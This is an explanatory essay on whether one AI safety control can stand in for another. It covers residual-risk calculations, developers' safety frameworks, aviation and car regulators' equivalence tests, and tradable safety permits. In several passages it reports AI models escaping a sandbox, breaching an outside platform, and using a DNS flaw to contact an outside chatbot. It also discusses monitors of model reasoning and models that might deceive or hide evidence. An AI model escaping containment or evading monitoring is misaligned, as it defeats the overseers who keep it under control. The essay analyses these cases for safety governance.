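# Offsetting and Compensating Safety Controls at AI Developers

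## What it means for one safety control to stand in for another

AI developers use safety controls, also called safeguards, to make serious harms less likely or less severe. A control can be software, such as a filter on a model's outputs, or a procedure, such as a review before release. A developer that lacks a control it is supposed to have may propose to rely instead on a different control on the same system, on good practice elsewhere in the company or, under some proposals, on credit bought from a competitor. Regulators of information security and pollution faced such proposals long before AI developers made them, and much of the vocabulary comes from those two fields.

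### A training cluster that is not yet sealed

Suppose a developer trains its models on a large cluster, and its own rules forbid connecting the cluster to the internet. A model in training writes and runs code, and a capable one could use an open connection to break into computers elsewhere. The engineers have closed most of the routes out, but a few services still need an outside connection, and rebuilding them will take three months. Managers want to start training now, so they offer closer monitoring instead. Automated detectors would read the model's reasoning and actions, and staff would halt the run if anything looked like an attempt to get out.

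This example is invented, but it resembles a real case. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox (a closed software environment for running untrusted code) and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then cut the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger isolation and much wider monitoring, both still in progress. OpenAI did not treat the monitoring as a substitute for the missing isolation, and it kept a significant number of workloads for Astra, its most capable model at the time, paused until engineers could move them to environments that met the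 new standard.

Managers in the invented company want to do what OpenAI declined to do with those workloads. The network barrier and the monitoring are both *controls* under one of the definitions in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "measure that is modifying risk". Monitoring that a developer offers in place of the barrier is a *compensating control*, a term best known from the security rules for payment cards. NIST defines compensating controls as those that an organisation uses in place of controls in a published baseline and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". "Comparable" is loose, and *equivalence* is the stricter claim that the substitute leaves *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all controls are counted, no higher than the required control would have left it.

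NIST's definition only partly applies to AI developers. NIST publishes its baselines, so an auditor can look up which control is missing. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, mostly write their own requirements, often as outcomes to achieve. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which mitigations safety will require. When nobody has specified the original control, it is hard to say what a substitute must match.

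### Calculating residual risk

Equivalence is a claim about quantities, even when nobody has measured them. The basic calculation works on one *risk pathway* at a time, that is, one route to harm:

residual risk = attempts or errors per year × chance that every layer fails × harm per failure

In one pathway, a model in training reaches an outside computer without permission. All the numbers below are invented. The model makes 100 attempts a year, and each success does $5 million of damage. "Monitoring fails" means that the detectors miss an attempt or staff do not stop it in time.

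| Arrangement | Isolation fails | Monitoring fails | Incidents per year | Residual risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required: complete isolation, ordinary monitoring | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 | $1 million |
| Shortfall: partial isolation, ordinary monitoring | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 | $10 million |
| Proposed: partial isolation, closer monitoring | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 | $1 million |

The unfinished isolation lets through ten times as much as the finished version would, and the closer monitoring misses a tenth as much as before. The two changes cancel out, so on these figures the managers are right.

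Two things could undo that result. The first is that the monitoring may miss more than 1 in 50 escape attempts, so somebody has to test it. If engineers stage 50 attempts and the monitoring stops every one, the true miss rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would leave nearly three times the residual risk of the required arrangement. Showing a miss rate of 1 in 50 or better takes about 150 staged attempts without a miss, and they must resemble the attempts a real model would make.

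Multiplying the layers' failure chances also assumes that they fail independently. The second factor should be the chance that monitoring fails *given that* isolation has failed. This can be far higher than 1 in 50 if one weakness defeats both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The calculation also has to be repeated for every pathway the missing control guarded. Complete isolation prevents intruders from getting in as well as the model from getting out. Detectors that monitor the model's reasoning do nothing to stop a thief who enters through the logging service and copies the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so the full shortfall remains on that pathway. Because a substitute can be equivalent for one risk and worthless for another, a claim of equivalence can be checked only if it specifies the pathway.

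### Three scopes of substitution

The running case is the most favourable kind because both controls sit on one system and face the same stream of attempts, so engineers can test the required arrangement against the proposed one. Such exchanges are common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that models with stronger behavioural alignment (training that shapes what a model is willing to do) "might need fewer access restrictions". Its members test controls individually to find the weak one, and together because controls that work in isolation can fail in combination. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise describes how the company relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and relies more on alignment and system-level controls once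 the model has wider access. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are enough.

Now suppose the developer leaves the connections open, adds no monitoring, and points to the forty researchers it has just hired to work on alignment. This is an *offset*, a reduction of risk in one place that a developer counts against a shortfall in another. A staged attack cannot test whether the offset is adequate. The open connections raise risk now, through a known pathway, while the research may reduce risk in some later year, for models that do not exist yet, or may produce nothing useful. To compare the two, someone must forecast the results of the research and measure the harm an escaped model could cause and the harm an alignment discovery could prevent in the same unit.

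Anthropic's current policy could allow such reasoning. In its risk reports, the company analyses the remaining risk separately for each threat model, then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. When it argues that it adds little to an already high industry-wide risk, it must also discuss the benefits of going ahead, including its ability to contribute to safety research. Anthropic does not present these benefits as compensation for a missing control. But weighing benefits against total risk sets no fixed limit on how far research can count in favour of weaker security, and an outside reader would have trouble telling that weighing from such compensation.

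Offsetting can also take place between companies. A *safety credit* is a recorded unit of safety performance that its holder can use to meet an obligation, and it is transferable if the holder can sell it. In the running case, the developer would buy credits from a rival whose isolation is better than the rules require. Whoever checks the deal must estimate residual risk at two companies instead of one and establish *additionality*, meaning that the rival would not have done the extra work without the credit. The rival's isolation also does not help contain the developer's model. If that model is the more dangerous of the two, the same improvement in isolation would not reduce harm equally at both companies.

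Even the companies have little of the information needed for such a check. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on how its competitors behave, and Anthropic warns in the policy that in many cases it will lack the information to determine whether the relevant scenario applies. A market in credits would need someone who can tell how safe developers are, which even a leading developer that follows its rivals closely cannot always do.

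### Where developers decide on substitutes

A developer usually sets out its requirements in a *safety framework*, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, counts twelve companies with such a policy in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Most such commitments remain voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, though a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company's practices match Californian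 and European requirements.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical framework as having two stages. The developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer applies mitigations and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. One control can stand in for another when the developer makes that judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Wording like this does not specify which controls to use, so a developer can swap one for another without breaking a rule or asking for an exception.

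A *safety case* shows more clearly what the swap changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to require them of AI developers, who would have to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Before the swap, a safety case for the running example would have rested on the claim that nothing can leave the cluster. With monitoring instead, the case needs separate evidence that the detectors notice an attempt, that an alert reaches someone in time, and that this person stops the run.

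Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this form. Its contents show an argument about misaligned models built from eight numbered claims, along with separate assessments for specific pathways. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. AI developers therefore cannot yet offer an argument for equivalence that would satisfy a nuclear regulator.

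All of this depends on *internal discipline*, meaning how reliably staff and managers meet their own safety requirements, report shortfalls and stop work when a requirement is unmet. The running case depends on it more than first appears, because monitoring, unlike a severed cable, works only if people act on it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages three teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity could therefore continue for an hour before tired staff have to interrupt an expensive training run on an uncertain signal.

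Companies support this discipline with formal channels. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously, gives them at least one executive to report to outside the responsible officer's reporting line, updates its board every quarter, and commissions an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. Whether such arrangements hold under commercial pressure is disputed. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

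### Layering, lowering the bar and waiting

Developers often say that they use several layers of protection, which can be mistaken for an argument for substitution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out two lines of defence: training methods that help build an aligned model, and system-level measures, such as monitoring and access control, that can limit harm even if the model is misaligned. Having one line does not justify leaving out the other. Substitution uses up the spare protection that layering provides, so two arrangements with the same average incident rate can differ considerably when a control fails. In the invented figures, the required arrangement and the proposed one both allow 0.2 incidents a year. But if monitoring fails completely, complete isolation limits incidents to one a year, while partial isolation allows ten.

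A developer that lowers a safety requirement changes the standard of protection, whereas one that substitutes a control claims to meet the same standard by other means. Anthropic changed its standard between two versions of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the latter alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic is therefore defending a different requirement, without claiming that it gives equivalent protection.

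Anthropic promises strict equivalence for some safeguards but not for others. For its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons, it says that specifics may change but that it will maintain "equally or more robust measures". For the mitigations in its risk reports generally, it promises to follow them or report noteworthy deviations, and to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not *significantly* increase risk. Under the second promise, several insignificant increases can add up to a lower standard without anyone having decided to lower it.

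A developer can also wait. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could first improve the protection of model weights and raise its alignment standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as precautionary. In the running case, the developer would wait three months, and the training run would pose no residual risk during that time. A substitute that reduces risk as much as complete isolation can therefore still leave more risk than waiting would.

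### Four positions

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what the developer with the half-sealed cluster may do. Some would let it train once it can show that total residual risk is no higher than it would be with complete isolation. Supporters of a priced market would let it cover the shortfall by buying credits from a developer that can reduce risk more cheaply. Others hold that certain controls, perhaps including the isolation of dangerous models, have no acceptable substitute. A fourth group would accept the monitoring temporarily, under strict conditions, while the engineers finish the isolation.

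## The case for judging safeguards by their combined effect

The developer with the half-sealed cluster can defend its plan on the principle that it may replace any control with any other, provided that total residual risk does not rise. Supporters of this principle argue that controls exist to prevent harm, and that a missing network barrier leads to harm only if a model gets out, or a thief gets in, and nothing else stops the damage. If two arrangements lead to that harm equally often, they argue, the two are equally safe, and a rule that allows one and forbids the other does not improve safety.

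### What a fixed list can cost

The formula for residual risk multiplies the failure chances of the layers, so halving any one of them halves the residual risk. A developer with limited money should therefore spend it where each halving costs least. Suppose that each halving of the isolation's failure chance costs $4 million, and each halving of the monitoring's miss rate costs $1 million (the figures are again invented). The required arrangement allowed 0.2 incidents a year. Spending $4 million on isolation would cut that to 0.1, while spending it on monitoring would halve the miss rate four times and cut incidents to 0.0125 a year. A rule that required spending the money on isolation would leave eight times as many incidents.

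These figures make the argument look stronger than it is. Each further halving usually costs more than the one before, so at some point a sensible manager would go back to improving the isolation. This doesn't strengthen the case for the fixed list, because the best mix still depends on costs that the list's writers could not have known. Like the earlier calculation, this one also assumes that the layers fail independently.

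Lists also go out of date, as Anthropic has described happening to its own. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic found that this schedule led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, kept on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reports that one round of tests finished three days late and that the delay let staff do a better job of drawing out what the model could do. The old policy also required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up, which the company's methods could not predict with confidence. Anthropic extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement.

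This is good evidence that a precise rule can divert effort from safety. But the company that failed to meet the rule also judged the failure harmless and then relaxed the rule.

A checklist can also mislead when a developer has every safeguard on it and is still exposed. OpenAI's models were inside a sandbox before they broke out in July 2026, so OpenAI would have met a checklist requirement for sandboxing. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal use of frontier models with access to tools.

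### Anthropic's move from safety levels to arguments

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a specific list of required controls. In October 2024 the company rewrote the requirements for its third level, ASL-3, to describe outcomes instead of safeguards. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic uses the levels only to describe protections it already has. For future models, it calls a list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make.

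Anthropic's October 2024 plans use the term "compensating control", which AI developers rarely do. The company was designing four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who has access, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower and deeper monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Some partners, such as safety testers, need the standard safeguards adjusted. To compensate, Anthropic planned to vet these partners for trustworthiness and for the value of their work.

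In the formula, vetting reduces the number of malicious attempts and a filter reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, so one can plausibly make up for the other. But this applies only to misuse by the partner. If a criminal steals the partner's login, the vetting offers little protection, and the criminal faces weaker filters than an ordinary customer would.

The current policy centres on a table that sets out Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry for each of four dangerous capabilities. To prevent its models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls, paid rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security measures. It promises equally or more robust measures, but sets a fixed baseline only for the filters, which must be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional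 Classifiers", the filters it built for this purpose. Engineers can test this by running the same attacks against the old and new filters and comparing the results. Anthropic does not specify whether each measure must keep its strength or only the set as a whole.

The industry column sets a looser standard. A developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic lists measures that the argument will "likely" require. These measures serve as supporting evidence, so a developer with better evidence could leave some of them out.

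The row on misaligned AI systems supports the claim that the best control changes as models change. It concerns models with enough access and skill to sabotage, for example, the training of their successors. Anthropic expects the early safety argument to be fairly simple and to rest largely on what the models cannot do. As models improve, that argument stops working, and a developer has to replace it with some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. A list of required controls written for early models would have included tests of incapacity that later models would fail, while one written for later models would have imposed heavy monitoring on early models too weak to need it.

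The most demanding row, on AI that can automate research, even allows political arrangements to reduce the need for security. Anthropic suggests protection roughly at the fourth of five levels that RAND, a research organisation, has defined for securing model weights. But it would base the requirement on the strongest likely thieves that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. An agreement between companies would then replace some security measures, and the protection it gave would depend on how reliable the agreement was.

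Anthropic also compares companies by their combined protection. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their "overall risk reduction posture", and to delay its own work until it can. This does not require it to match any single control. Under a separate commitment, when a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that standard, but will not necessarily delay its work.

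To make this reasoning visible, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Besides assessing the risk that remains, each must cover:

- the threat models considered and how the company chose them
- evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards in place and how effective they are
- noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, including temporary ones, and what they mean for overall risk

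A swapped control should therefore appear in the record, along with the company's view of its effect, though it may appear late. A report can describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later, so readers could wait about seven months to learn of a swap made just after the cut-off. Anthropic sets no numerical limit on residual risk, so readers can see its reasoning but cannot check it against such a limit.

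### OpenAI's layers from training to release

Anthropic describes what an argument must establish, and OpenAI's account of November 2026 shows how the mix of safeguards changes as a single model moves through the company. OpenAI relies on four layers: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes which layers OpenAI relies on most at each stage.

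| Stage | Where the model operates | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff tools, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for individuals and organisations | Alignment, automated filters and investigation after the fact |

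During research, OpenAI places models in sandboxes with few permissions, runs the sandboxes inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually test this containment by trying to break out. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds through a central system called Control Room, even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs.

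Isolation then ends when the model first gains access to the company's own code and messages, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before granting this access, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily staff can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past work in Codex, its coding tool. It adds the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version has. By default, employees who use Codex must also run a reviewer that flags risky operations and sends them back to the user.

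This is large-scale substitution, and OpenAI has a reasonable case for it. A model that staff cannot connect to anything has little practical use, and by this stage the company has more evidence about how the model behaves. The substitution is sound only if the tests predict how the model will act once it could gain access to much more.

An incident on 20 September gives some evidence about how the layers work together. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the cluster's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

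Someone who judges safeguards by their combined effect can point out that when one layer failed, another detected the problem. But the 35-second figure counts only the time after someone gives the order, so the run continued for far longer than that. Even though detection had worked, OpenAI also addressed the gap by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and adding blocks at two independent layers.

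OpenAI's safety review assesses a model and its safeguards together before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back a release. Its Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI expects the safety cases it is introducing to slow its releases.

### Who accepts the argument

OpenAI has judged models by their residual risk since the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Under that version, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the company could deploy a model only if its risk score after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. OpenAI could use any mix of mitigations that brought the score down. But it tied extra security measures to the level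 of risk before mitigation, which makes sense because filters and monitoring of a model's behaviour do not stop a thief from copying its weights.

The current version of OpenAI's framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a system with "High" capability, and also during development for a system with "Critical" capability. Staff write a Safeguards Report describing the safeguards and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections to the company's leaders, who make the decision. The board's safety committee can delay a release until its concerns are addressed, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*.

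The framework also applies this reasoning beyond the company. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Overall risk here means risk to the world, so a company can add a good deal of risk before the total changes noticeably. OpenAI limits this by promising to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These terms may change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

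At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic requires more scrutiny when the argument relies heavily on *marginal* risk, meaning that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers already create. The board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report, instead of only being informed after the decision.

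Google DeepMind combines the two approaches in the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. For deployment, staff develop safeguards together with a safety case, and the company makes a model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate for each dangerous capability level the model has reached. Staff can change the safeguards as long as the case remains adequate. To protect model weights, the company draws on RAND's scale to recommend a set security level for each capability level. As in OpenAI's first framework, the company has the most freedom to substitute safeguards against misuse through a product and the least against theft.

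### How aviation and car regulators test equivalence

Regulators accepted substitutes for required safety features long before these frameworks existed. The US Federal Aviation Administration can certify an aircraft design that does not meet one of its airworthiness rules if other factors compensate and "provide an equivalent level of safety".

The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules apply to the design. If the design cannot meet one of them literally, the manufacturer identifies the rule, describes how the design falls short and proposes compensating features. Suppose a rule requires coloured range markings on an engine gauge, and the new cockpit has a digital readout that changes colour instead. The manufacturer must show that pilots would recognise an overheating engine at least as reliably as they would with the markings. The FAA records both sides' positions in an issue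 paper. If the FAA accepts the argument, it issues a memorandum that states the rule, the compensating features and why they are enough. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the design or seek an exemption through a separate procedure.

The readout has to serve the purpose of the marking rule, and stronger landing gear would not compensate if the readout did not. This narrow comparison resembles checking whether safeguards are equivalent on one risk pathway.

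US car safety law allows a broader comparison. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can temporarily exempt a manufacturer from a safety standard on several grounds, including that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption.

The manufacturer files a petition that identifies the standard and explains how the vehicle departs from it, with test results showing how far it falls short. The manufacturer also describes any safety features beyond those the law requires and presents evidence that the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that complies. NHTSA publishes the petition for public comment before ruling on it. To grant an exemption, the agency must also find that it is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the safety law. In principle, better brakes could make up for a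 weaker roof, even though they protect people in different crashes. To limit exposure to such trade-offs, Congress restricted exemptions on this ground to up to two years at a time and at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any twelve months.

The car test comes closest to the principle that only total risk matters, and it shows that a legislature can write such a principle into law. The test applies only partly to AI developers. Both agencies compare a substitute with a written standard and can draw on decades of accident records. AI developers often have no such standard, and they have few incidents from which to estimate how often their safeguards fail. An aircraft's compensating feature also stays much the same for years, while a finding about one AI model may not hold for its successor.

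The paperwork would transfer more easily. A developer could write a memorandum like the FAA's that names the requirement it has missed, the pathway that requirement guarded, the substitute, and the evidence for the substitute. It could also limit exposure while there is little evidence, for instance by capping the number of training runs that rely on the substitute.

### When the developer judges its own case

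An aircraft manufacturer has to convince the FAA that a substitute safeguard is good enough, but under their own frameworks, AI developers make that judgment themselves. The people who decide are also responsible for the launch date, and they choose which evidence to collect. A vague standard such as "a strong argument" makes this worse because there is no agreed threshold for meeting it. Anthropic concedes that the flexibility it prefers "creates a challenge", since developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

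The evidence may become less trustworthy as models improve. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, when they may also be good at deception and hiding evidence. A developer would then be relying on its models' work to decide how many safeguards those models need. Anthropic recommends very high standards of proof at that stage, and careful analysis of whether key evidence could be suspect.

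The developers reply that they publish their reasoning and let outsiders examine it. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and discloses when it has redacted the public version. It aims to have outsiders review the reports and publish their disagreements. For now it requires outside review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Outside reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, so they may be commenting on a decision the company has already made.

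In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will send assessors into the company. Several of their tasks directly concern whether one safeguard can stand in for another. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will test four claims, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that the company could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards. If that claim is false, monitoring a model's reasoning is a poor replacement for a network barrier.

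Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi considers the four organisations credible and their investigations valuable, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

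Narrow access makes it especially hard to judge safeguards by their combined effect. Auditors can check a fixed list one item at a time, or divide it among themselves, but a claim about total risk depends on how the layers work together. An assessor who has studied only the monitoring can report how often it misses an attack, but cannot tell whether the company has loosened the isolation because of that figure. An outsider therefore needs to see more of the company to confirm that the result is safe when the developer has more freedom to substitute one safeguard for another.

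Both companies want rules that apply to other developers too. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, while leaving room for different technical approaches, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Anthropic goes further and would have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. A developer could still propose monitoring in place of isolation, but a third party could reject it.

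## The case for safety credits and tradable permits

Supporters of a market in safety credits and permits apply the argument about total risk to the whole industry. They argue that if the likelihood of a catastrophe matters, and not which developer prevents it, then the developers that can reduce risk most cheaply should do most of the reduction, and the others should pay them for it.

Public sources show no transferable safety credit scheme in force among AI developers. In its summary of what Californian and European law requires of them, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists incident reporting, model evaluation, risk management and whistleblower protection, but not tradable credits. According to *LLM Harms* (2025), policy discussions have suggested a market in permits for computing operations, but the idea still needs pilot schemes. The case for trading rests on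 economic theory, a few proposals and the record of pollution markets.

### Why economists favour trading

A regulator that wants less pollution can order every factory to cut its emissions by the same amount. Some factories can do so cheaply by changing fuel, while others have to rebuild. With tradable permits, the regulator sets only the total amount of emissions. A factory that can make its next reduction for less than the market price of a permit does so and sells the permit it no longer needs, while factories with more expensive reductions buy permits instead. Trading stops when the next reduction costs about the same everywhere, and at that point nobody could achieve the same total for less money.

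The regulator can get this result without knowing any factory's costs. A price also gives firms a reason to go beyond their targets, because they can sell each further reduction. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites research that credits permit systems with reducing air pollution at low cost.

### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) adapts the idea to training large models. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that regulators count compute, the amount of computation a training run uses. Cloud providers already meter and bill compute, whereas judging what a model can do is more subjective.

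Under his proposal, a regulator first decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signs of capability. It caps the compute available for those runs in a given period and issues permits, possibly by auction, denominated in units of compute. Independent evaluations of each developer inform a risk multiplier. Developers that demonstrate strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse need fewer permits per unit of compute, and others need more. Developers can trade permits. The regulator audits developers at random and imposes escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

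Christoph gives no formula, but the simplest one that fits his description is:

permits owed = compute used × risk multiplier

Under this formula, the cap limits weighted compute, so compute itself can still grow. If every developer halved its multiplier, the same number of permits would allow twice as much training. This strongly rewards better safeguards, but it also makes errors in the multiplier serious. If evaluators wrongly concluded that risk per unit had halved, the industry could double its training.

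Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. Regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run, and developers might split a large run into smaller ones below the threshold. Monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. He also acknowledges that early carbon markets issued too many permits and accepted questionable offsets, but he argues that imperfect pricing is better than none.

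### A trade between two developers

In a hypothetical example of such a market, developers A and B each plan to use 100 units of compute. A has good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.7. B, the developer with the half-sealed cluster, has a multiplier of 1.4. The regulator has issued 200 permits, 70 to A and 130 to B. B owes 140, so it is 10 short.

B could lower its multiplier to 1.3 for $20 million by sealing some of the remaining connections ahead of schedule. A could lower its multiplier to 0.6 for $5 million, which would free up 10 permits for it to sell.

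| Developer | Compute | Multiplier before | Permits owed before | Multiplier after | Permits owed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 0.6 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 1.4 | 140 | 1.4 | 140 |
| Total | 200 | | 210 | | 200 |

Any price between $5 million and $20 million for the 10 permits leaves both companies better off. At $12 million, A makes a profit of $7 million and B saves $8 million. Together they spend $15 million less on safety than they would have without the trade, and the industry still meets the cap.

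The saving does not depend on who first received the permits. If the regulator had issued 100 permits to each developer, B would have needed 40 more. A would have had 30 to spare and would have made the same $5 million improvement to free the other 10. B would have paid A much more, but the safety work would have cost the same. The regulator can therefore distribute permits by whatever rule seems fair without raising the cost of the reduction.

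Buying permits also has to be more attractive to B than cheating. If random audits catch one evader in five, the penalty has to be more than $60 million for the expected cost of cheating to exceed the $12 million price.

B's own hazard is 100 × 1.4 = 140 both before and after the trade. The regulator has prevented an increase in the industry's total hazard but has not reduced the hazard from the industry's most dangerous training run.

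A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever chimney it comes from, so it does not matter which firm emits it. The formula treats AI risk the same way, counting a run twice as large as twice as dangerous. If danger instead rose with the square of compute, one run of 200 units would be as dangerous as four runs of 100. A trade that moved permits from two medium-sized developers to one large one would then raise the risk without changing the number of permits.

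A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring more permits per unit for larger runs, or by capping the multiplier. If the cap were 1.2, B would have to improve its isolation whatever A did, and trading would apply only to improvements beyond what the cap required. Some critics would go further and never let lower risk on one pathway offset higher risk on another.

The cap also limits how much good A can do. When A improves its safeguards and sells the spare permits, B uses them, so the total stays at 200. The total falls only if A leaves permits unused or the regulator issues fewer.

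### A cap or a baseline

Bornstein and Bedi distinguish two kinds of tradable permit system. Under *cap-and-trade*, a governing body issues a limited number of allowances, which companies can trade but not create. A *credit programme* sets an emissions baseline. Companies that emit less earn credits for the difference, and companies that emit more have to buy them. The total number of credits has no limit, because each new company that beats the baseline earns new ones.

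The two can look identical at first. Suppose the regulator in the example set a baseline multiplier of 1.0 instead of a cap. After its improvement, A is 0.4 below the baseline on 100 units and earns 40 credits. B is 0.4 above the baseline and needs 40 credits, which it buys from A. The total hazard is again 200.

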